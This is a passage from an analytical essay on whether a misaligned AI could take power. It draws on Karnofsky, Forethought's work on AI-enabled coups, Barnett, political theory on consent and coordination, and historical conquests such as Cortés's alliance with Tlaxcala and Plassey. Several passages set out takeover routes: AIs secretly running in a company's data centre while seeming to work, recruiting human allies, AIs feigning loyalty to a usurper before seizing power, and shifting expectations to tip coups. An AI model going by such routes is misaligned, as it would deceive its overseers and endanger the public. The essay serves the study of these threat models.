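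Human allies recur in this part of the argument, both as owners on paper and as protection against attack. Karnofsky suggests ways to manage with fewer. An AI can rent server time online without meeting anybody, or AIs could secretly use a company's data centre as their headquarters while appearing to do the company's work. Both methods provide somewhere to run the software, but to build a weapons factory the AIs would need robots, a government willing to make a deal, or people who didn't know what they were building.

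The dependence on human allies is even clearer in Karnofsky's scenario of a cautious world that runs only a few human-level AIs. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of people, and have them rent more computers until it had a large population of copies. To outsiders, the group might look like a small investment firm. In this version the AI needs human allies to get from a few copies to many, so it can't rely on numbers instead of allies at the start.

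### Replacing a usurper's supporters

Humans who want to seize power also need supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove that need. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders is an important check on power. Robots could replace the soldiers, and software the officials. The new ruler could then dismiss even the people who had helped with the coup.

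Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist, during a crisis, that the army's new robots obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company might order its AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including systems the army buys. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to develop weapons or hack into the army's machines. The usurper wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

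All of this requires AIs that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and most of it requires robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI was plausible within five or ten years. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, cost alone would be unlikely to stop a government from replacing its troops.

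The argument about labour applies almost unchanged to a misaligned AI. Robot soldiers that would fire on a crowd for a president would also do so for an AI that controlled them, and a general strike would have as little effect against the AI as against the president.

The argument about authority applies less easily to a misaligned AI. The president in Forethought's scenario already commands the armed forces, and the chief executive already decides what the company's AIs work on. A misaligned AI holds no office, so it would have to break into the machines, wait until somebody put it in charge of them, or work through a person with the right to give orders. But a human usurper has to make AIs loyal to him, and developers don't yet know how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal. Securing the loyalty of the army's robots is easier for a misaligned AI if they run on copies of it.

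A human coup could also become an AI takeover. Davidson and his colleagues mention that a usurper might rely on AIs that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could succeed until the AIs seized power themselves. In that case the AIs would need one human ally with the right job, who would think they were working for him.

### Trading instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that a capable AI with unusual goals would need to take over. People have conflicting goals too, and most pursue them by working, trading and owning property under the law. Fighting is risky and destroys things that both sides could have used. An AI that could earn a good living lawfully might do better that way than by fighting, especially if the law protected its property and contracts.

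Whether a misaligned AI would do better by fighting than by trading depends on its chances of winning. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 100 to the AI and lawful trade would eventually bring it 30. If it had a 40% chance of winning a war and would lose 15 in the fighting whatever the outcome, it could expect only 25 (40 − 15) and should prefer to trade. With a 90% chance of winning and a loss of 5, it could expect 85 and should prefer to fight. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that are useful but beatable, and it gets weaker as they become more powerful.

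A defender of Barnett's view could reply that very capable AIs would probably earn much more by trading, too. If lawful work would eventually bring the AI 90, a war worth 85 would be a mistake. But AIs would then own nearly everything, and people might no longer be able to change how the world was run. Shulman's estimate excludes futures in which people freely decide that AIs deserve to share in running society, and he thinks a fair version of such a future is worth aiming for. Karnofsky is less hopeful about compromise. He expects that if AIs could defeat us entirely, the world would by default be run according to whatever goals they happened to have.

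Barnett's route also needs human cooperation, from customers, employees and courts. At present it also needs human owners, as Luna's shop does.

### Ruling people it still needs

An AI could benefit from seizing power even while it still needed people to keep civilisation running. It would soon shut down if it killed the engineers at its power stations, but human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled and have still found plenty to do with power. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did key physical jobs. After taking power, such an AI could stop developers from building rivals, put guards around its data centres, and become self-sufficient by having people build robots until it no longer needed human workers.

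It could not safely kill everyone before then. Shulman considers whether AIs might keep a "seed", a few remote facilities with enough equipment to rebuild industry after a catastrophe. He calls this an extreme technological demand. With current technology, the facilities would have to be very large because making chips requires long supply chains. A small seed would depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

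Human workers could threaten to stop working as long as an AI depended on them, as the subjects of unpopular governments sometimes do. Patel makes a related point about armed resistance, which defeated the United States in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its far better weapons. Shulman answers that American forces could destroy any fixed position but worked under ethical and legal limits and couldn't watch everybody. AIs could watch everybody, because they would have plenty of attention to give to it and billions of phones already have cameras and microphones.

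Surveillance would make it much harder to organise a revolt, but it is less useful for getting skilled work out of people who hate their employer. The chip factories Lee describes rely on thousands of specialists who know which settings a particular machine needs. A resentful specialist could do a lot of damage just by being careless, and an AI that understood the machine well enough to notice would almost be able to do without the specialist. Surveillance would work better for simple jobs, where the AI could see at once whether somebody had done what it asked. Lee hopes that people wearing earpieces wouldn't put up with such a life in any case.

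### Which answer holds when?

Until about 2030, an AI will need human workers because there will be too few useful robots to replace them, even if demand for robots surges as Denain and Rivière imagine. An AI that openly tried to take over in this period would need people to shelter and supply it, and some of them would probably have to know they were helping it take over. A small number of people would be enough only if the AI could make them far stronger than their opponents, and there is no good estimate of when an AI will be able to do that.

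Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of AI copies assumes an AI that can do any remote job. He assumed this AI would arrive in about 2036 and noted that a later date would make the population larger, so an earlier one would probably make it smaller. Once such an AI existed, AIs would have little use for human programmers, researchers or planners. They would still need people to do physical work and hold property until robots and changes in the law made this unnecessary.

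Waiting for people to build the robots depends least on human allies and most on hacking and concealment. It works only after governments have automated their armies and much of their industry, which could be in the mid-2030s or a little earlier if Cotra is right, but is more likely to be in the 2070s if Lee is right. A usurper who already commanded an army might not need to wait so long, because a few battalions of robots could be enough. An AI hiding behind that usurper could act at the same time.

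Lawful trade could begin much sooner, since AIs already run small businesses for human owners. An AI has the most reason to keep trading while it needs human workers and would probably lose a war. Once it became self-sufficient, it would have neither reason, and peace would depend on its goals or on other AIs willing and able to enforce the law.

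## Does political power rest on persuasion and loyalty?

When a president declares a curfew, officials publish the order, police patrol the streets, and most people stay home without ever meeting an officer. If enough of these people stopped cooperating, the order would have no effect. Several political theorists have concluded that all rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule. Martin (1989) calls this the consent theory of power in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a critical review of the theory's best-known modern version.

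If the theory is true, a misaligned AI would have to win over a very large number of people to rule a society, at least until machines could do their work. If it is false, the AI might need only a small group with enough weapons or money.

### Subjects, guards and helpers

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made an early version of this argument in about 1548, while still a student. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* asks why a million people serve a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He argues that the tyrant relies on other people to spy on his subjects and beat them. La Boétie tells the subjects, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," because the tyrant will fall without a fight if they stop supporting him.

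La Boétie goes on to explain why freedom is harder to win than this suggests. People born under a tyranny take it for granted, and many others profit from it. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and these maintain six thousand, who govern provinces or manage money. Below them are hundreds of thousands with a smaller stake. Everyone in this chain depends on somebody higher up for an income, and often for protection from the law. Almost as many people gain from the tyranny as would prefer liberty.

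Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how the few govern the many so easily. He answered in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force on their side, so rulers have only opinion to support them. People may believe that government is useful to them, that their ruler has a right to power, or that the government upholds property rights.

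Hume applies this even to military despots. He concedes that the sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals against their wishes, but says the sultan had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". So a ruler may need only his guards' good opinion.

Hume also considers whether fear could be enough. He replies that one man can overpower only a few people by himself, so the rest of a tyrant's power must depend on our own opinion of him or on "the presumed opinion of others". A man who hates the sultan will still obey if he expects the soldiers to obey, and each soldier may be obeying for the same reason. In principle, a ruler could stay in power even if nobody believed he deserved it, as long as everyone expected everyone else to obey.

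### What force can and can't do

The German sociologist Max Weber gave force a more central role. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Weber thinks people obey partly out of fear and hope, but that rulers also need them to see the rule as legitimate. People may see it that way because of long tradition, because of a leader's extraordinary personal qualities (charisma), or because they accept the legal rules that gave the leader his office.

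The ruler's staff also obey because they receive pay and social honour. Weber calls the fear of losing these the decisive basis of their solidarity with the ruler. On his account, the guards obey because of these inducements at least as much as because of persuasion.

Weber also notes that modern officials don't own the money, buildings or weapons they use. A feudal vassal paid for his own soldiers, so his lord had to keep him personally loyal. In a modern state, someone who gains recognised control at the top gets both the staff and the equipment, as the leaders of the German revolution did in 1918. So if an AI controlled a minister as its human proxy, officials would normally carry out the minister's lawful instructions without the AI having to persuade them.

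Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, thought that writers like Weber confused power with violence. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) defines power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on tools such as weapons. A robber with a gun can make one person obey at once, but a government's advantage in weapons lasts only while soldiers are willing to use them. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, she notes, weapons changed hands within a few hours. She also remarks that when student protests shook the French state in 1968, President de Gaulle had to travel to Germany to win the support of his generals because commands were not enough.

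Arendt accepts that weapons can sometimes defeat cooperation. Gandhi's nonviolent resistance succeeded against Britain, but she expects that against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany it would have ended in massacre and submission. She argues that violence can always destroy power but never create it. She thinks Stalin's own officials ended the worst of the terror because they saw that continuing it would paralyse the country.

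The American political scientist Gene Sharp is more optimistic about resistance. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, or how far people accept the ruler's right to command;
- human resources, the number and organisation of the people who help;
- the skills and knowledge of those people;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology;
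- material resources, including money, transport and communications;
- sanctions, the punishments a ruler can use.

Sharp argues that even sanctions depend on cooperation, although they are meant for people who don't consent. In a later essay published by Oxford University Press (2011), he calls them usually a key element of political power. But a ruler needs helpers to punish anyone, he argues, and the punishment works only if it frightens people into cooperating again. Soldiers often refuse to retreat from danger, and civilians might also refuse to give in. If they keep refusing despite the punishments, Sharp says, the end of the regime is in sight.

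Much depends on whether people can keep up their resistance. In Arendt's example of Gandhi facing Stalin, they couldn't. But she and Sharp agree that isolation makes resistance harder. She thinks terror works best when people are isolated from one another, and Sharp says a ruler can deal with subjects one by one unless they have independent organisations, such as churches, unions or town councils, through which to act together.

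Martin objects instead that societies don't divide neatly into rulers and subjects. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Workers could in principle walk out of a factory and start their own elsewhere, but the police would evict them from any land they occupied, and the company would hire replacements. The system can continue even if most people in it dislike it.

The police and the replacement workers are cooperating, as a defender of Sharp could point out. But if "consent" includes taking a job because one needs to eat, almost any stable society has it, and the theory does little to predict when it would end. Martin still considers Sharp's theory much more useful to activists than its academic rivals. Judging an attempt to take power, though, requires knowing whose cooperation a ruler needs and what would make those people withdraw it.

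### Why supporters stay loyal

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors proposed selectorate theory as an answer in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, S, is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and could in principle belong to the leader's coalition. The winning coalition, W, is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the electorate, and W may be about half of it. In a one-party state, S might be millions of party members and W a few hundred officials and officers.

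The size of the winning coalition, W, affects how a leader rewards supporters. A leader who divides $1 billion among 1,000 people can give each of them $1 million. If the coalition had 10 million voters, each would get only $100, and the leader would probably win more support by spending the money on roads or schools.

The ratio of W to S affects loyalty. A challenger has to persuade some of the leader's supporters to defect and can promise to pay them just as well. But once in office, the challenger can choose a new coalition from the whole selectorate and may drop the defectors. In the simplest case, where everyone in S has an equal chance of being chosen, a defector's chance of being in the new coalition is W/S.

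Suppose 1,000 supporters each receive $100,000 a year and the selectorate contains a million people. A defector would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping that income, worth an average of $100 a year. If the selectorate contained only 2,000 people, the chance would be one in two and the average $50,000. In the first case, supporters are so easy to replace that they stay even if the leader pays them badly, and a challenger would have to offer an enormous reward for the defection itself.

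This helps explain why La Boétie's favourites kept serving tyrants who often ruined them. But the equal-chances assumption is unrealistic for some supporters. A new ruler couldn't easily replace a general whose troops surround the capital, so the general would have much less to fear from changing sides. W is also hard to measure from outside, since even a ruler may learn whose support was essential only after losing it.

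An AI trying to recruit a dictator's supporters would have the same problem as any other challenger, and perhaps a worse one, because the supporters might expect it to replace them with machines. It could avoid the problem by working through the dictator, who already has a coalition.

### Backing the expected winner

Selectorate theory treats supporters as if each decided separately. In a coup, an officer's decision also depends on what the other officers are about to do. In *Seizing Power* (2014), based partly on interviews with people who took part in coup attempts in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. Officers want to avoid fighting each other and ending up on the losing side, so they back whoever they expect to win, which may not be the side with more troops or the side that more officers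 agree with.

The plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, while the government tries to show that it is still in control. Public broadcasts matter so much in coups because every officer hears the same message and knows that the others have heard it too.

An officer's own politics may have little effect on which side he backs in a coup. Suppose he gains 2 points for backing the side he prefers and loses 10 if the side he backs is defeated. If he prefers the president, he should stay loyal until he thinks the plotters have more than a 60% chance of winning. If he prefers the plotters, he should join them once he thinks their chance is above 40%. His preference therefore changes what he should do only when he puts their chance between 40% and 60%. Backing his preferred side would have to be worth at least 10 points to him before fear of defeat could never make him switch.

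The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the classic example of how such decisions can spread. A crowd of 100 people is in a square, and each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person will join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

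If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join, because everybody else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, and a survey of the crowd's opinions would probably find no difference between the two cases. If a single stranger then joined the window-breaker, the two people with threshold 2 would follow, and eventually the whole crowd would riot.

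This can happen without any of these people changing their mind about the government. So changing what people expect others to do can matter more than changing what they believe is right. An AI could start or prevent a riot by changing what one person believed about the crowd, while convincing 50 people in the square that rioting was wrong in principle might change nothing if they kept quiet and went on copying their neighbours.

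But the same example shows why a planner couldn't rely on this. Nobody knows everyone's threshold, and people may not know their own until the moment comes. A plan based on a very accurate survey could still end with only one person rioting. Some crowds are less fragile than Granovetter's. If 1,000 people had thresholds from 0 to 99, with ten people at each level, changing one person's threshold would make no difference. But a coup may depend on only a dozen commanders, and then a single unexpected decision could determine the outcome. Governments can also correct false impressions, for example by having the president appear on television after plotters announce that he has fled.

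### How dictators lose office

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 (68%). Popular uprisings removed 32 (11%), and another 30 (10%) stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20 (7%), and foreign intervention removed 16 (5%).

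These figures fit La Boétie's remark that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards. Most of the leaders in Svolik's count fell because people close to them stopped supporting them. Uprisings and public pressure together account for only about a fifth.

The public may have mattered more than the count shows, because it records only who finally removed the leader. If generals depose a president after a month of demonstrations, that counts as a coup, even if the demonstrations convinced them that he was finished. The count also leaves out dictators who died in office or left under the normal rules, so it can't show how many kept their insiders loyal to the end. And a coup often replaces one member of a ruling group with another, leaving everyone else as powerless as before.

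### Ruling with little consent

Slavery is the clearest case against the idea that rulers need the consent of the ruled. Enslaved people worked because their owners would punish or kill them if they didn't, and calling that consent would make the word meaningless. Arendt nevertheless counts slavery as evidence for her theory. She argues that no master could have held his slaves alone and that the system depended on the masters' organised solidarity. That seems right, but it means the necessary cooperation came entirely from the people who benefited.

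In 1968 the Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia to end its government's reforms, and the population resisted without weapons. Arendt treats this as a nearly pure contest between violence and power. She says that domination in such cases is difficult but not impossible, and that occupiers usually look for local people to govern for them. The Soviet Union found some, and they ruled for two decades. When it became clear in 1989 that Moscow would no longer send troops to protect them, they lost power within weeks. Until then, the obedience of Soviet soldiers had mattered more than the opinions of most Czechs and Slovaks.

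Wealth can also replace the public's cooperation. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in a 1979 coup and was still ruling more than forty years later. From the 1990s, foreign companies pumped oil, mostly off the country's coast, which gave the government large revenues that hardly depended on its citizens' work or taxes. A general strike would have cost it relatively little. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang for many years. He still needed the oil companies, the guards and the relatives who held important posts, but all of them had material reasons to cooperate.

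So La Boétie's slogan is wrong if it means that any oppressed people could free themselves by refusing to serve, but every ruler so far has needed willing cooperation from some organised group with enough weapons and money to deal with everyone else. That group can be small or foreign, and its members may cooperate for pay or because they expect the ruler to win, even if they don't believe in the ruler.

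How many more people a ruler needs depends on what the ruler wants done. Sharp points out that more extensive and detailed control requires more help. A few thousand skilled workers, many of them foreigners, can produce enough offshore oil to support a government. An AI that needed new chips would depend on far more people.

In 1969, Arendt named robot soldiers as the one development that could end rulers' dependence on willing enforcers. An AI that lacks such soldiers could still gain control of a state without convincing most of the population, as long as it won over the troops' commanders or made them expect it to win.

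Destroying loyalty to the existing government wouldn't be enough, because the people who stopped obeying it would not automatically obey the AI. Arendt observes that the French students of 1968 brought the state close to collapse almost by accident, but none of them was prepared to take over, and de Gaulle stayed in office.

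## How did small bands of conquerors use local allies?

In November 1519 the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire, with a few hundred men. Less than two years later he controlled the city, which was by then in ruins. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a post for the research group AI Impacts that such conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. His other examples are Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

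Kokotajlo points out that the conquerors had a minuscule share of the world's resources and knew very little about the places they invaded. Their technology and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. They also fought each other. Cortés was disobeying the governor of Cuba, and Pizarro's conquest turned into a civil war among Spaniards. They succeeded anyway. If an AI could do the same, it could take over without a superpower in Bostrom's sense, an ability greater than the rest of civilisation's combined. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are its real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down the people who don't.

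He wrote the post from Wikipedia articles, says he is not a historian, and accepts that three cases prove nothing about AI. Historians give the allies a much larger role than he does.

### What Tlaxcala wanted

Cortés marched inland in August 1519 with 300 Spaniards, 50 warriors from the Totonac people of the coast, 200 porters and 17 horses, according to a *Military History* article on HistoryNet. On the way he met the army of Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had been trying to subdue for nearly sixty years. After a few days of fighting, 50 of the Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. The porters could have carried only enough ammunition for seven to twelve hours of hard combat, so the Tlaxcalans needed only to surround the Spaniards briefly to finish them off.

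The Tlaxcalans stopped fighting the Spaniards because the Spaniards could be useful against the Aztecs. The Aztecs had encircled Tlaxcala and conquered or won over its allies, and Tlaxcala was perhaps no more than twenty years from defeat. In Mexican warfare, each army tried to break the other's line and pour through the gap, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish cannon, guns and crossbows could open a gap, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit it without the large Tlaxcalan army.

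Tlaxcala's domestic politics also helped the Spanish. Xicoténcatl the Elder, one of its four rulers, had argued for fighting them, and his rival Maxixcatl stood to benefit if the war failed. Xicoténcatl's son commanded the army and at first ignored an order to stop. Maxixcatl then withdrew his own troops, and the fighting soon ended.

The Tlaxcalans were already at war with the Aztecs, so Cortés didn't have to persuade them to want one. He had something scarce that could help them win. In return, they supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe refuge and knowledge of the country, as the archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021).

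Cortés needed the refuge within a year. In May 1520 he left Tenochtitlan for the coast, where Pánfilo de Narváez had landed with about 900 men and orders to arrest him. Cortés beat Narváez with fewer than 300 Spaniards and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned but had to flee on 30 June, losing two-thirds of his men (Fitch 2004, *Some Interpretive Ideas*). He recovered in Tlaxcala. If the Tlaxcalans had changed sides that summer, his expedition would almost certainly have ended there.

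The final siege lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. By Kokotajlo's estimate, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of their own side. The ranges are wide partly because conquistadors exaggerated their feats in the hope of royal rewards. HistoryNet's article puts the Spanish share at no more than 1%, even after later landings had increased their number perhaps eightfold. It describes the conquest as a Tlaxcalan victory for which the Spaniards took the credit.

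### Who was using whom?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing Restall's later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), says it shows that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city on the way that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. The siege of the capital was a war among local noble factions, and leading families of Texcoco, a former Aztec partner, changed sides. Another review, on HistoryNet, reports that Restall considers Cortés a mediocre and very lucky captain who survived other people's civil war.

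Montezuma, the Aztec emperor, also seems to have thought he could use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Restall's account. A Times Higher Education reviewer complained in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* that Restall's *Seven Myths* sometimes attacks opinions that hardly any modern reader holds. But Restall isn't the only source of evidence that the local allies were important.

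If Restall is right that Cortés wasn't directing his local allies, the conquest is poor evidence that a cunning outsider can direct much larger groups of people. Kokotajlo argues that his own conclusion would be even stronger if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, since an AI wouldn't need one either. That follows only if an AI also had whatever did bring the Spaniards to power.

The conquerors were able to use local allies partly because the allies misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Carballo explains that a dominant Mexican city usually demanded tribute from other cities but left their politics and religion alone. The allies expected something similar from Spain, which instead began to impose direct rule. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, and its soldiers joined Spanish campaigns from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Huber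 and Schwaller (2025), in *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma*, describe how a Tlaxcalan delegation visited King Philip II in 1584 and one noble returned with a coat of arms and privileges for himself and his city. By then the Tlaxcalans were claiming that they had always been loyal to Spain, and one of their illustrated histories showed local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys in 1519.

### Taking an empire from the top

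Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers. According to Lakeman's essay *Conquest of the Incas*, which is based largely on Kim MacQuarrie's popular history, 62 of them were horsemen, and they had about a dozen guns and four cannon. The Inca Empire had 8 to 10 million people, but only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas, who had conquered most of their territory in the previous sixty years. Two sons of the late emperor, Atahualpa and Huascar, had just fought a four-year civil war, which Atahualpa won.

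In November Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. For months the Spaniards used him as a coerced human proxy, relying on him to stay alive and to give orders. Weber's point about modern officials also applies here, because whoever controlled the emperor could use his staff. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in 1533, allied with his enemies and installed another royal, Manco Inca, as a puppet.

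Manco escaped and led a great revolt in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cusco, the capital. The Spaniards eventually had more than 1,000 soldiers in Peru, though Lakeman says they rarely had more than 500 in one place. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, fought alongside the Spaniards. Huanca lords later gave Spanish courts itemised accounts of the men and supplies they had provided and asked for compensation. Spain gained complete control only in 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

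### Ports in the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo had never heard of Albuquerque when he began his post. He predicted from the stories of Cortés and Pizarro that there would be another like them from the same period, and he found Albuquerque's when he looked for one. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and often faced enemies with more cannon. In 1510 he took Goa, on India's west coast, with help from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who had suggested the target. In 1511 he captured Malacca, the great trading city near modern Singapore, with about 1,200 men, including a few hundred Indian soldiers. Chinese merchants who had quarrelled with the city's sultan lent him boats.

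In 1513 Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and merchants could go on using that route. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success in writing that he had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade by that year. Albuquerque also had an easier task than Cortés. Holding a fortified harbour and collecting customs duties requires far fewer people to obey than governing millions does, and Portuguese warships could usually protect and supply a harbour by sea.

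### Buying a general at Plassey

The East India Company, a British trading company with its own army, gained control of Bengal by winning over a commander on the other side. Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, had captured the Company's base at Calcutta in 1756. He had also made enemies of several of his generals and of the Jagat Seths, the bankers who financed his state. These generals and bankers secretly agreed with the Company to replace him with Mir Jafar, one of his senior commanders, who promised the Company enormous payments.

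The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Robert Clive, the Company's commander, had about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian soldiers in its pay. The nawab had perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators commanded most of them and kept them out of the fighting. Clive lost about twenty men. He couldn't be sure which side Mir Jafar would take until the battle was under way, because Mir Jafar had stayed in touch with both. On Singh's account, we would expect an officer to do this when he isn't yet sure who will win.

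A merchant named Omichund, who had carried messages between the conspirators, had earlier threatened to expose the plot unless he got a share of the money. Clive showed him a forged treaty that promised him a share and left that promise out of the real treaty.

After the Company won a battle in which most of the opposing army didn't fight, Mir Jafar became nawab and emptied the treasury to pay his debts. When he could no longer satisfy the Company, it replaced him with his son-in-law in 1760. By 1765 the Company controlled Bengal, a province of more than 20 million people, and had the right to collect its taxes.

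### Did disease do the work?

One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked whether European diseases, to which people in the Americas had no immunity, explained the conquests better than technology or cunning. Kokotajlo replied that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro but had nothing to do with Albuquerque's success. Albuquerque's case shows that outsiders could take ports without an epidemic, but not that they could take an empire. Plassey is some evidence that they could, since Europeans in Bengal were more likely to die of local diseases than to bring new ones.

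In Mexico the timing supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox arrived in 1520, probably with the force sent to arrest Cortés, so it can't explain why Tlaxcala had already allied with him. It also killed his allies, including Maxixcatl. Historians disagree about how bad it was. McCaa (1994), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, disputes Francis Brooks's description of the outbreak as "a mild attack". Notes titled *Smallpox and catastrophe* describe the 1520 epidemic as devastating but rank those of 1545–46 and 1577–79 as worse. Disease may therefore explain the fall of Tenochtitlan less well than it explains how Spain kept Mexico and could stop treating its allies as equals.

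Disease may have mattered more at the start in Peru, because the old emperor and his chosen heir both died shortly before the civil war. Lakeman blames smallpox, though he adds that Inca successions normally involved fighting. The diagnosis is also uncertain, since the Inter-American Institute argues that the emperor's symptoms fit bartonellosis, a local infection spread by sand flies. Researchers have since found the first direct DNA evidence of smallpox among the Inca, but CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* notes that the date of the first major outbreak is hard to establish. Lakeman puts the early deaths at around 200,000, or about 2% of 10 million people. If he is right, the deaths of the emperor and his heir helped Pizarro more than all the others combined, but some other estimates exceed half the population.

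An epidemic that killed nine in ten of the empire's people would still have left a million to face 168 Spaniards, but comparing those numbers understates how much it would have helped the Spaniards. A population that has lost most of its officials, farmers and commanders can't act together as well as a healthy population of the same size.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he selected only successful conquests. He says the conquistadors didn't have many failed attempts, and that three such successes from one small region can't be a coincidence. But some attempts did fail, and two of the failures involved men from these same stories. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. Four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico City eight years later.

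Hernando de Soto's failure is harder for Kokotajlo to explain, because he thinks the conquerors' strategic skill came from experience. De Soto had made his fortune as one of Pizarro's captains. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, and he seized local chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. But a chief there might control only a few towns, so each hostage gained him little, and his alliances were brief. He died on the Mississippi in 1542, and about half his men got out alive, having conquered nothing. In Guatemala, the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Empires, where people were used to obeying orders from a single capital, were easier to take over than regions of small independent communities.

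Kokotajlo didn't list every expedition of the period and count the successes, which a fair test would require. Luck and missing failures also affect the evidence about outsiders in politics. A smaller comparison can still rule out some explanations.

| Expedition | Advantage in weapons | Local help | Epidemic among opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Large, but ammunition was scarce | Tens of thousands of warriors | From 1520, on both sides | Conquest |
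| Peru, 1532–72 | Large, especially horses | Atahualpa's enemies and subject peoples | Probably before the invasion | Conquest |
| Goa and Malacca, 1510–11 | Mainly ships | A privateer's men, merchants' boats | None that mattered | Two ports |
| Plassey, 1757 | Moderate | Generals and bankers | None that mattered | Control of Bengal by 1765 |
| Florida, 1528 and 1539–43 | Large | Little, and brief | Uncertain | Failure |

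Superior weapons weren't enough, since the Florida expeditions had them and still failed. According to the American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say*, weapons gave Cortés some advantage but couldn't have defeated so large a society alone. Success in Asia didn't require an epidemic. Every success involved local help, but five hand-picked cases can't show how often such help would be enough.

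It makes little sense to divide credit for the victory in Mexico between weapons and allies. Tlaxcala would have had little reason to spare the Spaniards if they had lacked cannon, and the Spaniards would have run out of ammunition without Tlaxcala's help. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors trained to use Cortés's equipment could have taken over Mexico. But if those warriors had been Tlaxcalans, their confederacy would have had most of what it wanted from the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalans might well have destroyed the Aztec Empire, though they would have lacked Spain's ships and settlers to rule Mexico afterwards.

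### What an AI would share with them

An AI could be in Cortés's position in 1519, an outsider with a scarce advantage to offer. Carl Shulman uses these conquests to discuss what an AI could bargain with. A country losing a long war might accept an AI's help for the same reasons Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés. The AI would have to find a group that already had an enemy and was afraid of losing, but it wouldn't have to change what the group wanted. Several such groups might each believe they were using the AI.

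The offer is worth much less if someone else can match it. The Tlaxcalans couldn't get cannon anywhere else, but a government today might get similar advice from another company's AI, one that its own staff had tested.

The Spaniards were also physically present in the battle line with their own weapons, so allies who turned on them had to fight them, whereas people who turned on an AI could try to switch it off.

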